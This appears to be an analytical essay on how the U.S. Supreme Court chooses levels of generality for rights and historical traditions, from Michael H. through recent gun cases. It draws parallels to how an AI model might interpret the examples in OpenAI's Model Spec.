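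According to Harrison (2013), Robert Bork, a former judge and another prominent advocate of restraint, read the guarantee of equal protection at the level of racial equality and no higher. Harrison says he stopped there on grounds of democracy and judicial restraint, because he thought a judge had no guidance about any higher level. Bork apparently found Scalia's rule too loose. Cook repeats a story that Bork wrote "Nino, tighten footnote 6" in Scalia's copy of one of his books.

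Bruce Ackerman (1992), in *Liberating Abstraction*, replied to Easterbrook that conservative judges were narrow only about rights and interpreted the powers of government as abstractly as anyone, a pattern he called "abstract powers, but particular rights". In 1817 President James Madison vetoed a bill to pay for roads and canals because he thought it stretched the power to regulate commerce among the states too far. By 1942 the Court was letting Congress regulate wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm, on the theory that home-grown wheat competes with wheat in the market. Ackerman did not want to return to Madison's view, but he found that the judges of his own day accepted this broad reading of powers without hesitation.

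Easterbrook's 1996 article contains an answer of sorts. He pointed out that the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, but has no clause about judicial review. So one might reasonably give Congress more room than judges. But this is a claim about how a government should divide its authority, and it needs an argument like any other. A reader who adopts the narrow reading of rights for this reason may be right, but has still taken a side.

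In *Finding Rights Specifically*, Safranek and Safranek (2007) defended narrow descriptions of rights by attacking broader ones. Tribe and Dorf had faulted Blackmun's "right to be let alone" for not specifying what harm to others it allows. The Safraneks replied that the right Tribe and Dorf preferred, to control one's intimate associations, has the same defect, because it leaves open whether a man may beat his wife or a couple may take heroin together.

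A court could answer that it considers the state's reasons for punishing violence at the second stage, after it has recognised the right. That answer is less reassuring if Cook is correct that the second stage almost never saves a law. The Safraneks show that a broad right needs limits and that somebody has to choose them, but it doesn't follow that defining a right narrowly involves no choices.

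### Which tradition, and a tradition of what?

As Scalia said, broad descriptions let judges impose their own values. Tribe and Dorf argue that this objection applies equally to finding and describing a tradition, which a judge must do before using footnote 6.

Many long-standing practices have never had legal protection. Homosexuality and households other than the nuclear family are as old as most things judges call traditional. In 1879 the Court dismissed polygamy as a practice of Mormons and of "Asiatic and African people". Tribe and Dorf note that this description covers most of the world. They think the traditions judges recognise tend to be the conventions of the middle-class majority. A judge choosing between a tradition of condemning gay people and a tradition of tolerating private differences can't decide by asking which is older.

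The absence of a law is also ambiguous. American states began to pass minimum-wage laws only in the early twentieth century. The earlier absence of such laws could mean that Americans had a traditional right to work for any wage, but Tribe and Dorf think it more likely that legislators had not considered the matter before industrialisation.

Even a clear enactment can belong to two traditions at once. Thomas Jefferson wrote Virginia's law on religious liberty, and it reads like a statement of Enlightenment principle. But much of its political support came from religious dissenters who believed themselves infallible and lacked the numbers to establish churches of their own. The statute suggests that Virginia had a tradition of toleration, while the attitudes behind it make that doubtful. It is unclear which of the two is the more specific guide to the tradition. Tribe and Dorf liken the choice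 to one Scalia himself had complained about in another case, having to judge "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Scalia's use of history in *Michael H.* illustrates the difficulty. He wrote that he had found nothing in the older sources specifically about a natural father's power to claim parental rights over a child born into another man's marriage. He relied instead on the old presumption that a wife's child was her husband's, and on a 1957 survey of who could challenge it. The survey listed eight states that restricted such challenges, and no decision specifically allowing the natural father to bring one. By 1989 a number of states appeared to let him do so, but Scalia replied that this didn't matter because the relevant tradition was about who had parental rights, not who could prove paternity.

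Brennan accused Scalia of shifting ground. Scalia had an answer, since Michael wanted paternity for the rights that came with it, and a declaration with no legal consequences would have been of little use to him. Still, "who may prove paternity" and "who has parental rights" are both quite specific descriptions of what the tradition was about, and footnote 6 doesn't help a judge choose between them. Scalia put the burden of proof on Michael, so a lack of evidence counted against him. One can defend that on Easterbrook's grounds, but it is a rule about who should lose in case of doubt, and judges don't find such a rule by looking closely at a tradition.

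Scalia had conceded in a 1989 article that American courts would not uphold public flogging or branding hands today, even if someone could prove that nobody in 1791 thought these punishments cruel and unusual. Most people would agree. But a judge who follows specific traditions except when they are intolerable also needs some way of telling which ones are intolerable.

### Three facts about Michael

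Even if judges agreed on what counts as a tradition, they would still need a way to rank traditions from most to least specific. Scalia thought that after traditions about the fathers of children conceived in adultery, the next most specific were traditions about natural fathers in general. Tribe and Dorf ask why a judge couldn't instead drop the fact that the parent is a man, and look at how the law treats mothers who conceive in adultery. Or she could drop the mother's marriage to Gerald, and look at unmarried fathers whose child's mother was also unmarried. Each of these is one step of abstraction from Scalia's starting point, but in a different direction.

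Scalia could reply that he never had to take that step, since he had found a tradition exactly on point. Tribe and Dorf's best argument is that he hadn't found one, because "the natural father of a child adulterously conceived" is already a general description of Michael. It leaves out irrelevant details such as his hair colour and age, but also his long, if interrupted, relationship with Carole and his part in bringing up Victoria, which many people would think important.

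Their fuller description is of a natural father whose child was conceived in an adulterous but long-standing relationship, and who played a major, if sporadic, role in the child's early life. Probably no tradition deals with precisely that man. So the judge has to leave something out. To simplify a little, take three facts:

- Michael was Victoria's natural father.
- Her mother was married to someone else.
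- He had helped to raise her.

If we leave out Michael's relationship with his child, he is one of the adulterous fathers who, according to Scalia, got nothing from the law. If we leave out the adultery instead, he is one of the fathers with a real relationship to their children, whom Brennan's precedents protected. Each description keeps two of the three facts, so neither is more specific than the other. Tribe and Dorf conclude that Scalia had no better reason for leaving out the relationship than Brennan had for leaving out the adultery.

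A defender of Scalia might object that the old presumption made no exception for men who had helped to raise the child, so a rule against all adulterous fathers covers Michael without leaving out any facts about him. This is a good point about the presumption, but the same argument also works in Michael's favor. If the Constitution protects all natural fathers who have a substantial relationship with their children, it protects him. The two rules conflict in his case, and anyone who says the first wins because it is more specific is just assuming that adultery is the more important fact.

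Tribe and Dorf call the idea of a most specific tradition incoherent, which seems too strong. A description that contains every fact in another and adds more is clearly more specific. So a judge who follows footnote 6 can't skip from Michael's situation to emotional attachments in general while there are closer traditions to consult. She can't rely on "parenthood" alone either, so Scalia had a point against the word Brennan used. But Brennan's actual test was about biology and an established relationship, which is no less specific than biology and adultery. Footnote 6 restrains judges who generalise too fast, but it doesn't determine which fact they should give up first.

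The choice of facts can also prejudge the question. In another footnote, which three other justices joined, Scalia objected to considering Michael's liberty apart from its effect on Gerald and Carole. He compared this to asking whether there is a liberty to fire a gun without mentioning that the bullet hit someone. Tribe and Dorf reply that if a judge always describes a liberty together with the harm the state wants to prevent, hardly any liberty will look worth protecting. The freedom to criticise officials, for example, becomes the right to libel them. Such descriptions are more specific, and accurate as far as they go, but they come close to deciding the case for the government. Brennan counted at least six places where the opinion described Michael as the "adulterous natural father" or something similar.

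O'Connor's objection was more modest. In a one-paragraph opinion, she accepted Scalia's treatment of Michael's claim but thought that footnote 6 might be "somewhat inconsistent" with earlier decisions, in which the Court had sometimes described traditions more broadly. These included *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), which struck down a ban on interracial marriage, and *Turner v. Safley* (1987), which protected prisoners' right to marry. A judge who looked for the most specific tradition in 1967 would have found a long history of laws against interracial marriage, but the Court considered the freedom to marry instead. O'Connor didn't want to "foreclose the unanticipated" by committing the justices to one method in advance.

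Brennan wrote that the Court would have decided at least five cases differently if it had looked for specific traditions, including the cases on contraception and one in which an unmarried father kept his children after their mother died. Scalia answered that in the contraception cases the Court had not acknowledged and then rejected a long-standing tradition of withholding the right. This may be true of what the justices wrote, but it doesn't show that no such tradition existed.

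A defender has a better reply for *Loving*, because the Court also relied on equal protection there. Cook would use equal protection to deal with the persecution of minorities and let tradition govern due process. Tribe and Dorf doubt that this avoids the problem. Virginia had argued that its ban treated the races equally because it punished both spouses. One can see the flaw in that argument only by describing the case more broadly, as one about people choosing whom to marry and a state using race to stop them. A judge who insists on narrow descriptions under one clause has no obvious reason to give them up under the other.

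### A model told to read narrowly

A developer could adopt a rule much like footnote 6 and tell its model to read every example in the specification as narrowly as possible. This sounds like a way to keep the model's own values out of its reading. OpenAI's example of the tobacco business plan illustrates how the rule would work.

A completely literal reading would apply the example only to that request in those words, which would make it useless, because almost nobody will send the same message again. The model therefore has to ignore some details. Suppose the next user says that she is 45, lives in Kentucky, grows tobacco on her family's farm and wants a plan for a brand of cigars. None of this is in the example. Most readers would immediately ignore her age and state, much as they ignore Michael's hair colour, and would probably ignore the farm and the cigars too.

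Another user asks for the same plan and mentions that the authorities closed his last tobacco company for selling to minors. This isn't in the example either. It could be an incidental detail, like the farm, or it could change what sort of case this is, like Michael's part in raising Victoria. The instruction to read narrowly doesn't settle which. If the model treats every additional fact as taking a request outside the example, the example covers almost nothing. If it treats only the important ones that way, it needs a view about what is important, and reading narrowly was supposed to keep such views out.

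The problem gets worse when a request resembles two examples. In OpenAI's tooth fairy example, the model is meant to bear in mind that a child may be listening. Suppose someone who writes like a ten-year-old asks for a tobacco company business plan for a school project. The tobacco example matches the task and the product and suggests a brisk, complete plan, while the tooth fairy example matches the likely audience and suggests some thought about who will read it. A sensible model might do both by writing a simple plan that mentions why selling cigarettes to children is illegal. But a model that looked for the single most specific example would first have to decide whether a shared product is closer than a shared audience, which is the same problem as with the line and the rock.

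Some requests match no example, such as a request for a eulogy for an uncle who was a difficult man, or for advice on whether to report a colleague. Scalia's answer to the corresponding problem in law was to reason from the next most specific tradition. A model could do the same with examples, but it would then be generalising, and it would have to choose a direction. It could sensibly turn to the specification's general principles instead, but then its response would depend on those principles and how generally it read them, and the narrow reading of the examples would not affect it.

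Easterbrook's judge can show restraint by leaving a statute in force when she finds no law that settles a dispute about it, and the people affected at least know which rule applies to them. A model with no applicable example lacks that option because it has to give some reply. A refusal is also a reply, and sometimes it is the kind of unhelpfulness that the tobacco example warns against. The developer can revise the specification later, as a legislature can amend a statute, but the user will already have received her answer.

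Narrow reading may still be a good policy for a model, depending on which mistakes one most wants to avoid. But a developer who asks for it also has to say what the model should do when no example fits. OpenAI publishes few examples and its models receive an enormous number of requests, so that instruction would govern most of what the models do.

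## Can the reasons given for a decision fix how broadly it applies?

Tribe and Dorf's alternative to footnote 6 is for judges to look at the reasons courts gave for earlier decisions as well as at who won. Many rules fit the result of a case, but a judge can use the court's reasons to discard the ones that have nothing to do with why it reached that result.

### Harlan's continuum

The method starts from Justice Harlan's dissent in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961). Connecticut had made it a crime to use contraceptives, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on the law because the state had hardly ever enforced it. Harlan thought that the Court should have ruled, and that the law was unconstitutional as it applied to married couples.

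The Constitution doesn't mention contraception or marriage. But Harlan argued that the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment is "a rational continuum", not just "a series of isolated points" such as free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Tribe and Dorf describe his method as interpolation and extrapolation. Roughly, a judge treats the listed freedoms like points on a graph, works out what connects them, then fills in the gaps and continues the line.

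Two of the listed freedoms concern the home. The Third Amendment stops the government from lodging soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent, and the Fourth bars unreasonable searches. Connecticut could enforce its law without doing either. Harlan asked why anyone would protect a house from soldiers and searches, and answered that it was out of "solicitude to protect the privacies of the life within". Making a husband and wife account for their sex life at trial would violate that privacy even if no policeman entered their bedroom.

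Tribe and Dorf imagine a government that conspires with television networks to broadcast subliminal messages before an election, urging viewers to keep it in office. The messages don't stop anybody from speaking or worshipping. But freedom of speech and religion make little sense without freedom of thought, so a judge could find a violation without naming the exact clause.

The reasoning is persuasive in both cases, but a judge still has to decide where to stop. Harlan stopped at marriage. He said states could keep punishing adultery and homosexuality, which they had always forbidden, whereas they had always fostered marriage. Tribe and Dorf use his method to defend gay couples, and acknowledge in a footnote that he would have disagreed. More than one principle fits the same set of examples. *Reflections on Unenumerated Rights* (Tribe, 2007) traces the early twentieth-century freedom of contract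 to the same kind of extrapolation. The Court used that right to strike down limits on working hours, and later abandoned it.

### From reasons to a rule

Harlan connected clauses of the Constitution. Tribe and Dorf connect precedents in much the same way:

1. Find the concerns that actually moved the court in the earlier cases.
2. Sort the facts of those cases into essential and non-essential ones.
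3. State the right those cases protected, at a level of generality that matches the concerns, without looking at the new claim.
4. Only then ask whether the new claim falls under it.

The third step exists because a lawyer who knows what her client wants can usually describe the precedents in a way that covers it. Tribe and Dorf want judges to ask whether a proposed right is "a mere concoction for litigational purposes". They think judges can often recognise a concoction because it fits the results of the earlier cases but not the reasons given for them. The rule that fundamental rights begin with a vowel is an extreme example, since no court has given spelling as a reason.

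Reasons can also settle which way to generalize from the facts, which a list of material facts can't do. Suppose the court in Oliphant's broken-engagement case had explained that the father won because parents usually know their children's interests. A mother would then win too, but a jealous friend would lose.

To illustrate the method, Tribe and Dorf imagine a law professor asking students who have not yet heard of *Roe* whether *Griswold* would have come out differently if it had concerned abortion. In *Griswold*, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, Connecticut had convicted the executive director and the medical director of its Planned Parenthood League as accessories, for advising married people about contraception and prescribing a contraceptive.

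Some facts are easy to sort. Nearly everyone would say that the intimate act in *Griswold* was essential to the case and that the race of the parties was not. Tribe and Dorf compare this to the way we think about people. We can ask what would have happened if Richard Nixon had lost the 1968 election, but not what would have happened if he had been a moose. Similarly, a *Griswold* about driving without a seat belt would be a different case.

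Abortion is a harder case, and the students disagree about it. One group says that the home was essential, because the Court had asked whether we would let police search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms". Women generally have abortions in clinics and hospitals, so this group concludes that *Griswold* doesn't protect abortion. The other group says that the marriage was essential. They argue that a ban on abortion would harm a couple's relationship at least as much as a ban on contraceptives, so *Griswold* should protect the use of both.

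The first group relies on a bedroom search that the Court only imagined, since the accused in *Griswold* had given advice and a prescription. The second group relies on marriage, which the Court set aside in 1972 when it extended the right to single people. Even someone who accepts that marriage was essential needn't accept the conclusion. Charles Fried, arguing for the federal government in a 1989 abortion case, read *Griswold* as protecting the details of marital intimacy from violent intrusion, and denied that this included ending a pregnancy.

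Tribe and Dorf concede that there may be no correct answer. The exercise is still useful because it reduces an open-ended dispute about "liberty" to a dispute about two or three facts. They claim that students trained on footnote 6 couldn't have the discussion, since a judge who wants the most specific rule has no way to say which facts she may drop. This is a little unfair to Scalia, whose footnote was about traditions. Tribe and Dorf extend it to precedents because he read the precedents in *Michael H.* just as narrowly.

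### A triangle on a globe

A judge may settle on a rule and then meet a case that seems to refute it. To address this, Tribe and Dorf draw on Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics who studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples.

One can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° by placing a copy of the triangle beside the original so that three angles meet along a straight line: one from the original, one from the copy, and the gap between them. Together they make 180°, and the gap equals the original triangle's remaining angle. This last step depends on Euclid's fifth postulate, an assumption about parallel lines.

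Now someone draws a triangle on a globe, with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator. The angles at the equator are 90° each, so they make 180° before one has counted the angle at the pole. Lakatos identified three responses:

- *Monster-barring:* deny that the figure is a triangle.
- *Exception-barring:* admit that it is one, and say that the theorem holds for all triangles except those on spheres.
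- *Lemma-incorporation:* find the step, or lemma, that fails on a sphere, and make it a condition. The theorem then holds for triangles on any surface where the fifth postulate is true.

A mathematician who just adds the exception, without looking at what went wrong in the proof, can't tell how many more exceptions there are. For example, the angles of a triangle on an egg also add up to more than 180°, so her amended theorem is still false there. She would have excluded the egg too if she had found the faulty step.

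Tribe and Dorf see monster-barring in the Court's decisions about who may sue. In 1968 the Court let a taxpayer challenge federal spending on religious education. In 1982 it turned away taxpayers who objected when the government gave property to a Christian college, reasoning that Congress had acted under a different clause. But a taxpayer can lose more when the government gives property away than when it spends money.

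Judges engage in exception-barring when they keep a holding and discard its rationale. The holding survives, as the theorem does for flat triangles, but nobody has explained why it should. Tribe and Dorf's main example is a 1990 case about two Native Americans who lost their jobs and were refused unemployment benefits for using peyote, an illegal drug that their religion required in its rituals. In 1972 the Court had excused Amish children from school after the eighth grade because the state's interest was not strong enough to override their families' religious freedom. Scalia, writing for the majority in 1990, said that such cases had combined religion with some other right, such as that of parents to direct their children's education. The Court ruled against the peyote users, whose claim rested on religion alone.

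Scalia's rule fits the Amish result, but Tribe and Dorf argue that it misstates the Amish reasoning. They also argue that a court weakens its precedents when it ignores the reasons for them, since one reason to follow a precedent is the belief that it was well reasoned. O'Connor, who agreed that the peyote users should lose, objected to judging a doctrine by the "win-loss record" of the people who had relied on it. The same objection applies to Oliphant's advice to study what courts do and not what they say, which Tribe and Dorf accept as a way to predict decisions but not as a way to make them. Scalia's reading had some basis, though, because the Amish case was about parents and schooling. He and his critics were therefore also disagreeing about which facts were essential.

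The comparison with mathematics fails at an important point, because a judge can dispute the counterexample itself, whereas no mathematician can reply that the angles of a triangle on the globe add up to 180° after all. Suppose a judge reads the precedents as protecting intimate associations, and a colleague objects that such a right would cover gay sex, which he takes to be plainly unprotected. She can answer that gay sex is protected too, without looking for a faulty step in her reasoning. They disagree about whether he has found a counterexample at all. Lakatos can therefore help a judge who has accepted a counterexample to revise her rule honestly, but he can't help her decide whether to accept it.

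### Whose reasons?

The method assumes that a decision has a rationale and that the rationale has a definite breadth, but neither is always true. In two decisions from the 1920s, the Court relied on the right to bring up one's children to strike down laws on what schools could teach and where children had to study. Harlan observed that by 1961 it would probably have relied on freedom of expression and conscience instead. The family rationale could extend the decisions to contraception, while the expression rationale could extend them to books and speeches.

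Judges who agree on a result can also disagree about the reasons when they decide it. In *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the majority found a right of privacy in the "penumbras", or margins, of several listed rights. Harlan agreed that the law was invalid but objected to tying liberty to that list. He relied on the Fourteenth Amendment alone. By convention the majority's reasons count, but in *Michael H.* no opinion had a majority.

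Harvard University's *Assisted Suicide*, a teaching text on constitutional law, explains why such choices always have a moral component. Anyone who responsibly decides which of several open possibilities she ought to choose is making a moral judgment, even if she relies on a country lawyer's intuition without a moral theory. Tribe and Dorf would agree, since they claim only that their method limits the judge's choice more than footnote 6 does.

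There is some evidence that it limited theirs. They think the constitutional protection of peaceful assembly and of the home supports a right of intimate association in private more clearly than a right to make decisions about having children. So they find *Bowers v. Hardwick* badly wrong but *Roe* "a closer and more difficult case", and they see no right to hold a surrogate mother to her contract if she decides to keep the child. Tribe was a prominent defender of *Roe*, so he would presumably have found it an easier case if he had simply worked backwards from the results he liked. But a judge who started from Harlan's emphasis on marriage could follow the same steps and rank the cases differently.

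### The Ninth Amendment and kleptomania

When the reasons allow more than one reading, Tribe and Dorf favour the more general one. They rely on the Ninth Amendment, under which the Constitution's list of rights must not be read to "deny or disparage" other rights that the people keep. They infer from it a presumption in favour of generalising, though they don't claim that it creates any particular right. The presumption puts the burden on whoever denies that a right exists, whereas Scalia had put it on Michael in *Michael H.*

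The inference is weak. If a club's rules list five privileges and add that members have others, a reader learns that the list is incomplete, but not that she should read the five items broadly. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griswold v. Connecticut*, rejected the Ninth Amendment as a ground for striking down the contraception law. He thought this argument, like the due process argument, amounted to a claim that judges may strike down any law they find "irrational, unreasonable or offensive". Even a judge who accepts the presumption needs to know in which direction to generalise.

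Robert Bork objected to the whole approach, seeing no more reason to raise the level of generality to protect unconventional sex than to raise it far enough "to protect kleptomania". Tribe and Dorf answer that the Constitution's repeated references to property rule out a right to steal, while nothing in it rules out a right to control one's intimate associations. They also deny that Bork can avoid such judgments by keeping to the listed rights. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a "speedy" trial without setting a time limit, so a judge who decides whether three years in jail before trial is too long also goes beyond the words.

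This argument rules out protecting kleptomania, but theft is an easy case. Tribe and Dorf argue similarly against a right to sell narcotics to a consenting adult, which they think conflicts with the Constitution's concern for life. An opponent of *Roe* could cite the same concern against a right to abortion. The text excludes some generalisations, but people will disagree about which ones when the subject is more contested than theft.

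Most specifications have no equivalent of the Ninth Amendment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closest in a sentence that delegates "all remaining power" to developers, users and OpenAI's system messages, subject to the rules nobody can override. That sentence covers who may give instructions but doesn't settle how broadly to read an example. When two of the rules nobody can override conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction, which is closer to the opposite presumption.

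A general presumption would also work badly. The rights in the Bill of Rights all limit the government, so reading them broadly mostly limits it further. But a specification contains examples of both helping and refusing. Generalising from the tobacco plan would make a model help more, while generalising from the forged doctor's signature would make it refuse more. If a model generalised freely from both, the two examples would conflict on many requests.

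### A rationale nine words long

OpenAI gives a brief rationale for the tobacco example. The label on the disapproved answer reads "Emphasizes needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company". The caption mentions intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental, and the example comes from a section called "Assume best intentions". One can apply Tribe and Dorf's steps to these:

1. *Concern:* people shouldn't have to defend a lawful choice to a model before it helps them.
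2. *Facts:* the demand for justification is essential, and so, presumably, is the fact that tobacco is legal. The business-plan format isn't.
3. *Rule:* when someone asks for help with something lawful, don't make them justify it first.
4. *Test:* the would-be payday lender gets a plan. The tobacco founder gets one too, and the model may add a line about lung cancer, because the line doesn't ask the founder to justify anything.

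The label settles how to treat the line about lung cancer, which the approved and disapproved answers alone left open. The caption makes this unclear again, since many people would call an unrequested warning judgmental. The section title suggests a different reading. Suppose a founder says that he despises smokers and looks forward to taking their money. Assuming good intentions would no longer be a reason to help him, but the principle that nobody should have to justify a lawful business would still apply.

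OpenAI also has something like the third step. It doesn't want "lower-level content", such as a user's message, to influence how a model interprets higher-level principles. This instruction is most obviously aimed at users who try to argue a model out of its rules, but a model that followed it would also avoid choosing a reading to suit the request. The instruction may be hard to follow, because a model that has the specification in its input usually starts reasoning only after it also has the request. OpenAI could make this easier by writing the rule beside the example in advance.

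A judicial opinion contains much more than a label and a caption. The judges set out the facts, answer the losing side and explain how the decision fits with earlier ones, and a dissenter often points out what the majority has left unclear. OpenAI's disapproved answer helps a little in the same way, since it shows which position OpenAI rejected. But OpenAI doesn't say why demanding a justification is wrong. If the demand is insulting, a tactful question might be acceptable. If it is merely unhelpful, the model could give the full plan and put the ethical questions at the end. If the model shouldn't judge lawful choices at all, neither response would be acceptable. With a sentence or two, OpenAI could make its reason clear to a human reader, but it takes experiments to find out what a model would learn from the explanation.

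OpenAI also doesn't answer the best argument for the disapproved response, which is that tobacco kills people. A court that ruled for the tobacco founder would have to address it. The court might say that the harm is irrelevant as long as the product is legal, or that the harm counts but isn't enough to justify the questions. On the second view, a founder whose legal product kills faster might have to answer the questions.

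## How has the Supreme Court chosen levels of generality since Michael H.?

Only two justices signed footnote 6, and no majority has adopted Tribe and Dorf's method instead. The Supreme Court still has to choose a level of generality whenever somebody claims a right that the Constitution doesn't list. Since 2022 it has also had to decide how broadly to read old laws, because governments now defend gun restrictions by comparing them with earlier ones.

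### From assisted suicide to abortion

In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), doctors and terminally ill patients challenged a state law against helping anyone commit suicide. They claimed a liberty to control the manner of one's death. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had joined footnote 6, required a "careful description" of any claimed liberty, and he redescribed this one as a right to commit suicide with someone else's help. The challengers lost because the law had rejected that right for centuries.

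Rehnquist's description was narrower than the challengers', but it wasn't the most specific possible. It left out that the patients were dying and wanted a doctor's help, which they presumably thought were the most important facts. Requiring a "careful" description doesn't settle which facts a judge should include. O'Connor, whose vote Rehnquist needed for a majority, left open whether a competent person in great suffering might have some right to control an imminent death.

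The justices evidently cared about the wording. In the critique *The Levels-of-Generality Game*, Yale law professor Siegel (2025) credits O'Connor with changes to the *Glucksberg* opinion that protected earlier decisions about liberty. In 2010 Scalia, writing only for himself, restated the requirement as a "careful, specific description" of a "narrowly defined" right, which brought it much closer to footnote 6.

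The Court chose the broader description in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). Texas had convicted two men under a law against sex between people of the same sex. Kennedy, writing for five justices, overruled the decision against Michael Hardwick and rejected its description of the claim as a right to engage in sodomy. He thought this demeaned the claim, much as it would demean a married couple to say marriage is about the right to have sex. He described the liberty as adults' freedom to conduct their personal relationships in private without being punished as criminals. But he never called this right fundamental, which left lower courts unsure how far the decision reached.

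In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), Kennedy, again writing for five justices, defined the right at issue as the right to marry. The dissenters looked for a tradition of same-sex marriage and found none. Kennedy relied on *Loving* and *Turner*, the marriage cases that O'Connor had cited against footnote 6 in an opinion he joined. He said Rehnquist's approach might have been appropriate for assisted suicide, but the Court had not used it for marriage and intimacy. If past practice defined a right, he wrote, "new groups could not invoke rights once denied".

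This is a good reason to distrust the narrowest description, but it doesn't show how broad the description should be. People who want to marry two spouses are also a new group, as Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in dissent, and the phrase "right to marry" leaves open whether the number of spouses matters.

The Court returned to a narrow description in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe*. Justice Samuel Alito relied on *Glucksberg* and asked about a right to abortion, not a right to autonomy. By his count, 28 of 37 states banned abortion in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment took effect, though Siegel notes that critics dispute the number. Alito rejected the broader description because, he argued, autonomy "at a high level of generality" could also protect drug use and prostitution. None of these, he wrote in a passage quoted on the constitutional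 law blog Balkinization (2024), "has any claim to being deeply rooted in history".

Alito's objection that an unlimited right to autonomy would also cover drugs and prostitution is fair, but an intermediate description was available. Even White, in ruling against Hardwick, had read the precedents as recognising a right to decide whether to beget or bear a child. That right covers abortion but not drugs or prostitution, so Alito needed a different argument to reject it. He argued that abortion differs from contraception and marriage because it destroys potential life.

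Alito also used this argument to reassure people who worried about other rights. As Siegel points out, a count of state laws in 1868 would have defeated the couples in both *Obergefell* and *Loving*. Alito's answer is that abortion differs from those cases because it involves potential life. A reader may accept that distinction, but it rests on a judgment about potential life rather than on the count of state laws.

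### Old laws and the principles behind them

The day before *Dobbs*, the Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, which struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. The Constitution does list a right to bear arms, so under Justice Clarence Thomas's test, conduct that fits those words is presumptively protected, and the government must show that its law is consistent with the country's tradition of regulating guns. The government usually looks for an old law that is "relevantly similar". Judges compare how and why the two laws burden gun owners, but the old law needn't be a "historical twin".

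In these cases judges describe old restrictions, so a narrow description favours the person claiming the right. In *Dobbs* it favoured the state.

Siegel objects that lower courts applied two levels of generality at once. They read "arms" generally enough to cover rifles that nobody had in 1791, but required modern regulations to closely resemble old ones. The right is in the text and the exceptions aren't, which is a reason to make the government prove its case. But that doesn't justify allowing for two centuries of change in weapons and not in regulations.

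In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), most of the justices agreed. Federal law bars people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. An appeals court had struck down the ban because early American law required some violent people to post a bond for good behaviour but didn't disarm them. Siegel suggests it didn't do so because the long guns in common use took a while to load, and people rarely used them to kill relatives in anger.

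The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, with only Thomas, the author of *Bruen*, dissenting. Roberts wrote that the Court's precedents did not describe "a law trapped in amber". He reasoned that since the right covers more than muskets and sabres, the government must be able to go beyond the regulations of 1791. Judges should therefore ask whether a new law fits the principles behind the old ones. Old laws about bonds and about menacing people with weapons, he found, supported the principle that the government may disarm someone who threatens to hurt others.

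In Rahimi, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately about the level of generality. She said that old regulations reveal "a principle, not a mold", so a judge who demands a close match has set the level too low. But a judge can also state the principle so generally that it "waters down the right". She thought the Court had found "just the right level of generality" in this case, and declined to commit herself further. Justice Neil Gorsuch was more worried about judges who derive broad principles of their own. He voted to uphold the law because, as Siegel reports, he thought the old bond laws worked in the same way and for the same reasons. Even Gorsuch had to generalise a little, because the old laws demanded a bond and the modern one banned having a gun.

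Sometimes the history does rule out a reading. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), the government had prosecuted a Texan who kept a gun at home and used marijuana about every other day. It compared him to the "habitual drunkards" whom early American laws allowed officials to jail, commit to asylums or make post a bond. The government argued that those laws applied to people who regularly used intoxicants. Gorsuch, writing for the Court, replied that they applied to people who drank so much that they could not manage their own affairs.

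Both descriptions fit a habitual drunkard, but the government's also fits John Adams, who drank a tankard of hard cider with breakfast. Early Americans drank so much that a law against regular drinkers would have reached a large part of the country, and nobody applied the drunkard laws that way. A description can therefore fit everyone a law covered and still be too broad, because it also fits people the law left alone. No justice dissented, but Gorsuch left open whether the government could win by proving that a particular person's drug use made him dangerous.

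### Four lessons from the poaching laws

A week later the justices split six to three over a different set of old laws in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026). The case concerned a Hawaii law that made it a crime to carry a gun onto private property open to the public, such as a shop or petrol station, without the owner's express permission. Under the usual rule, a licensed gun carrier may enter unless the owner objects.

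Hawaii relied on eighteenth-century laws that required permission to carry guns on other people's land. Most of them concerned hunting. Maryland's, for example, was part of an act to encourage the killing of wolves, crows and squirrels. The justices drew four different lessons from these laws:

- *Alito, for the majority:* a state may prevent the particular harms of unauthorised hunting, such as stolen game and stray shots.
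- *Barrett, concurring:* a state may restrict guns in specific places that are prone to a particular abuse of them.
- *Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting:* a state may guard against the harms that people with guns can cause on someone else's land.
- *Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justice Sonia Sotomayor:* a state may protect an owner's right to exclude armed visitors, and prevent the harms they can cause.

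Hawaii wins under Kagan's and Jackson's lessons and loses under the other two. The result therefore depended on how the justices described a few statutes whose wording was mostly undisputed.

Barrett openly discussed which level of generality to use. Hawaii had argued that the old laws let a state protect an owner's control over who enters, which she called "too high a level of generality". Hawaii had restricted guns but not other things visitors might bring, so it needed a reason for treating guns differently. She also called a principle limited to poaching "too narrow", since poaching was the misconduct that colonial legislators happened to face. At the level she chose, Hawaii failed because it had identified no particular abuse and had applied its rule to hardware stores and restaurants alike.

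Barrett's and Kagan's principles are both at a middle level of generality, but they widen the old laws in different directions. Barrett's would support a state's ban on guns at a public fairground where shootings keep happening, while Kagan's wouldn't reach that ban because the fairground isn't private land. Kagan's principle supports Hawaii's law, but Barrett's doesn't. Both justices ruled out the extremes, but they still had to choose between principles in the middle, and that choice decided the case. No other justice joined this part of Barrett's opinion.

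Jackson accused the majority of reading the old laws at the lowest possible level of generality. This is a little unfair, because Alito asked what harm poachers did and argued that a concealed handgun in a shop causes none of that harm, since other customers won't notice the gun. Jackson called that speculation. They disagreed about the effects of guns in shops as well as about the level of generality, and no rule about generality would have settled the disagreement about effects.

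### Does a law from the Black Codes count?

Hawaii also cited an 1865 Louisiana law that banned carrying guns on another person's "premises or plantations" without consent. The law was part of the state's Black Code, one of the sets of laws that Southern legislatures passed after the Civil War to keep freed slaves subordinate. Alito said it should be disregarded because it was neither widespread nor widely accepted, and because it was a tool for disarming Black people who needed to defend themselves.

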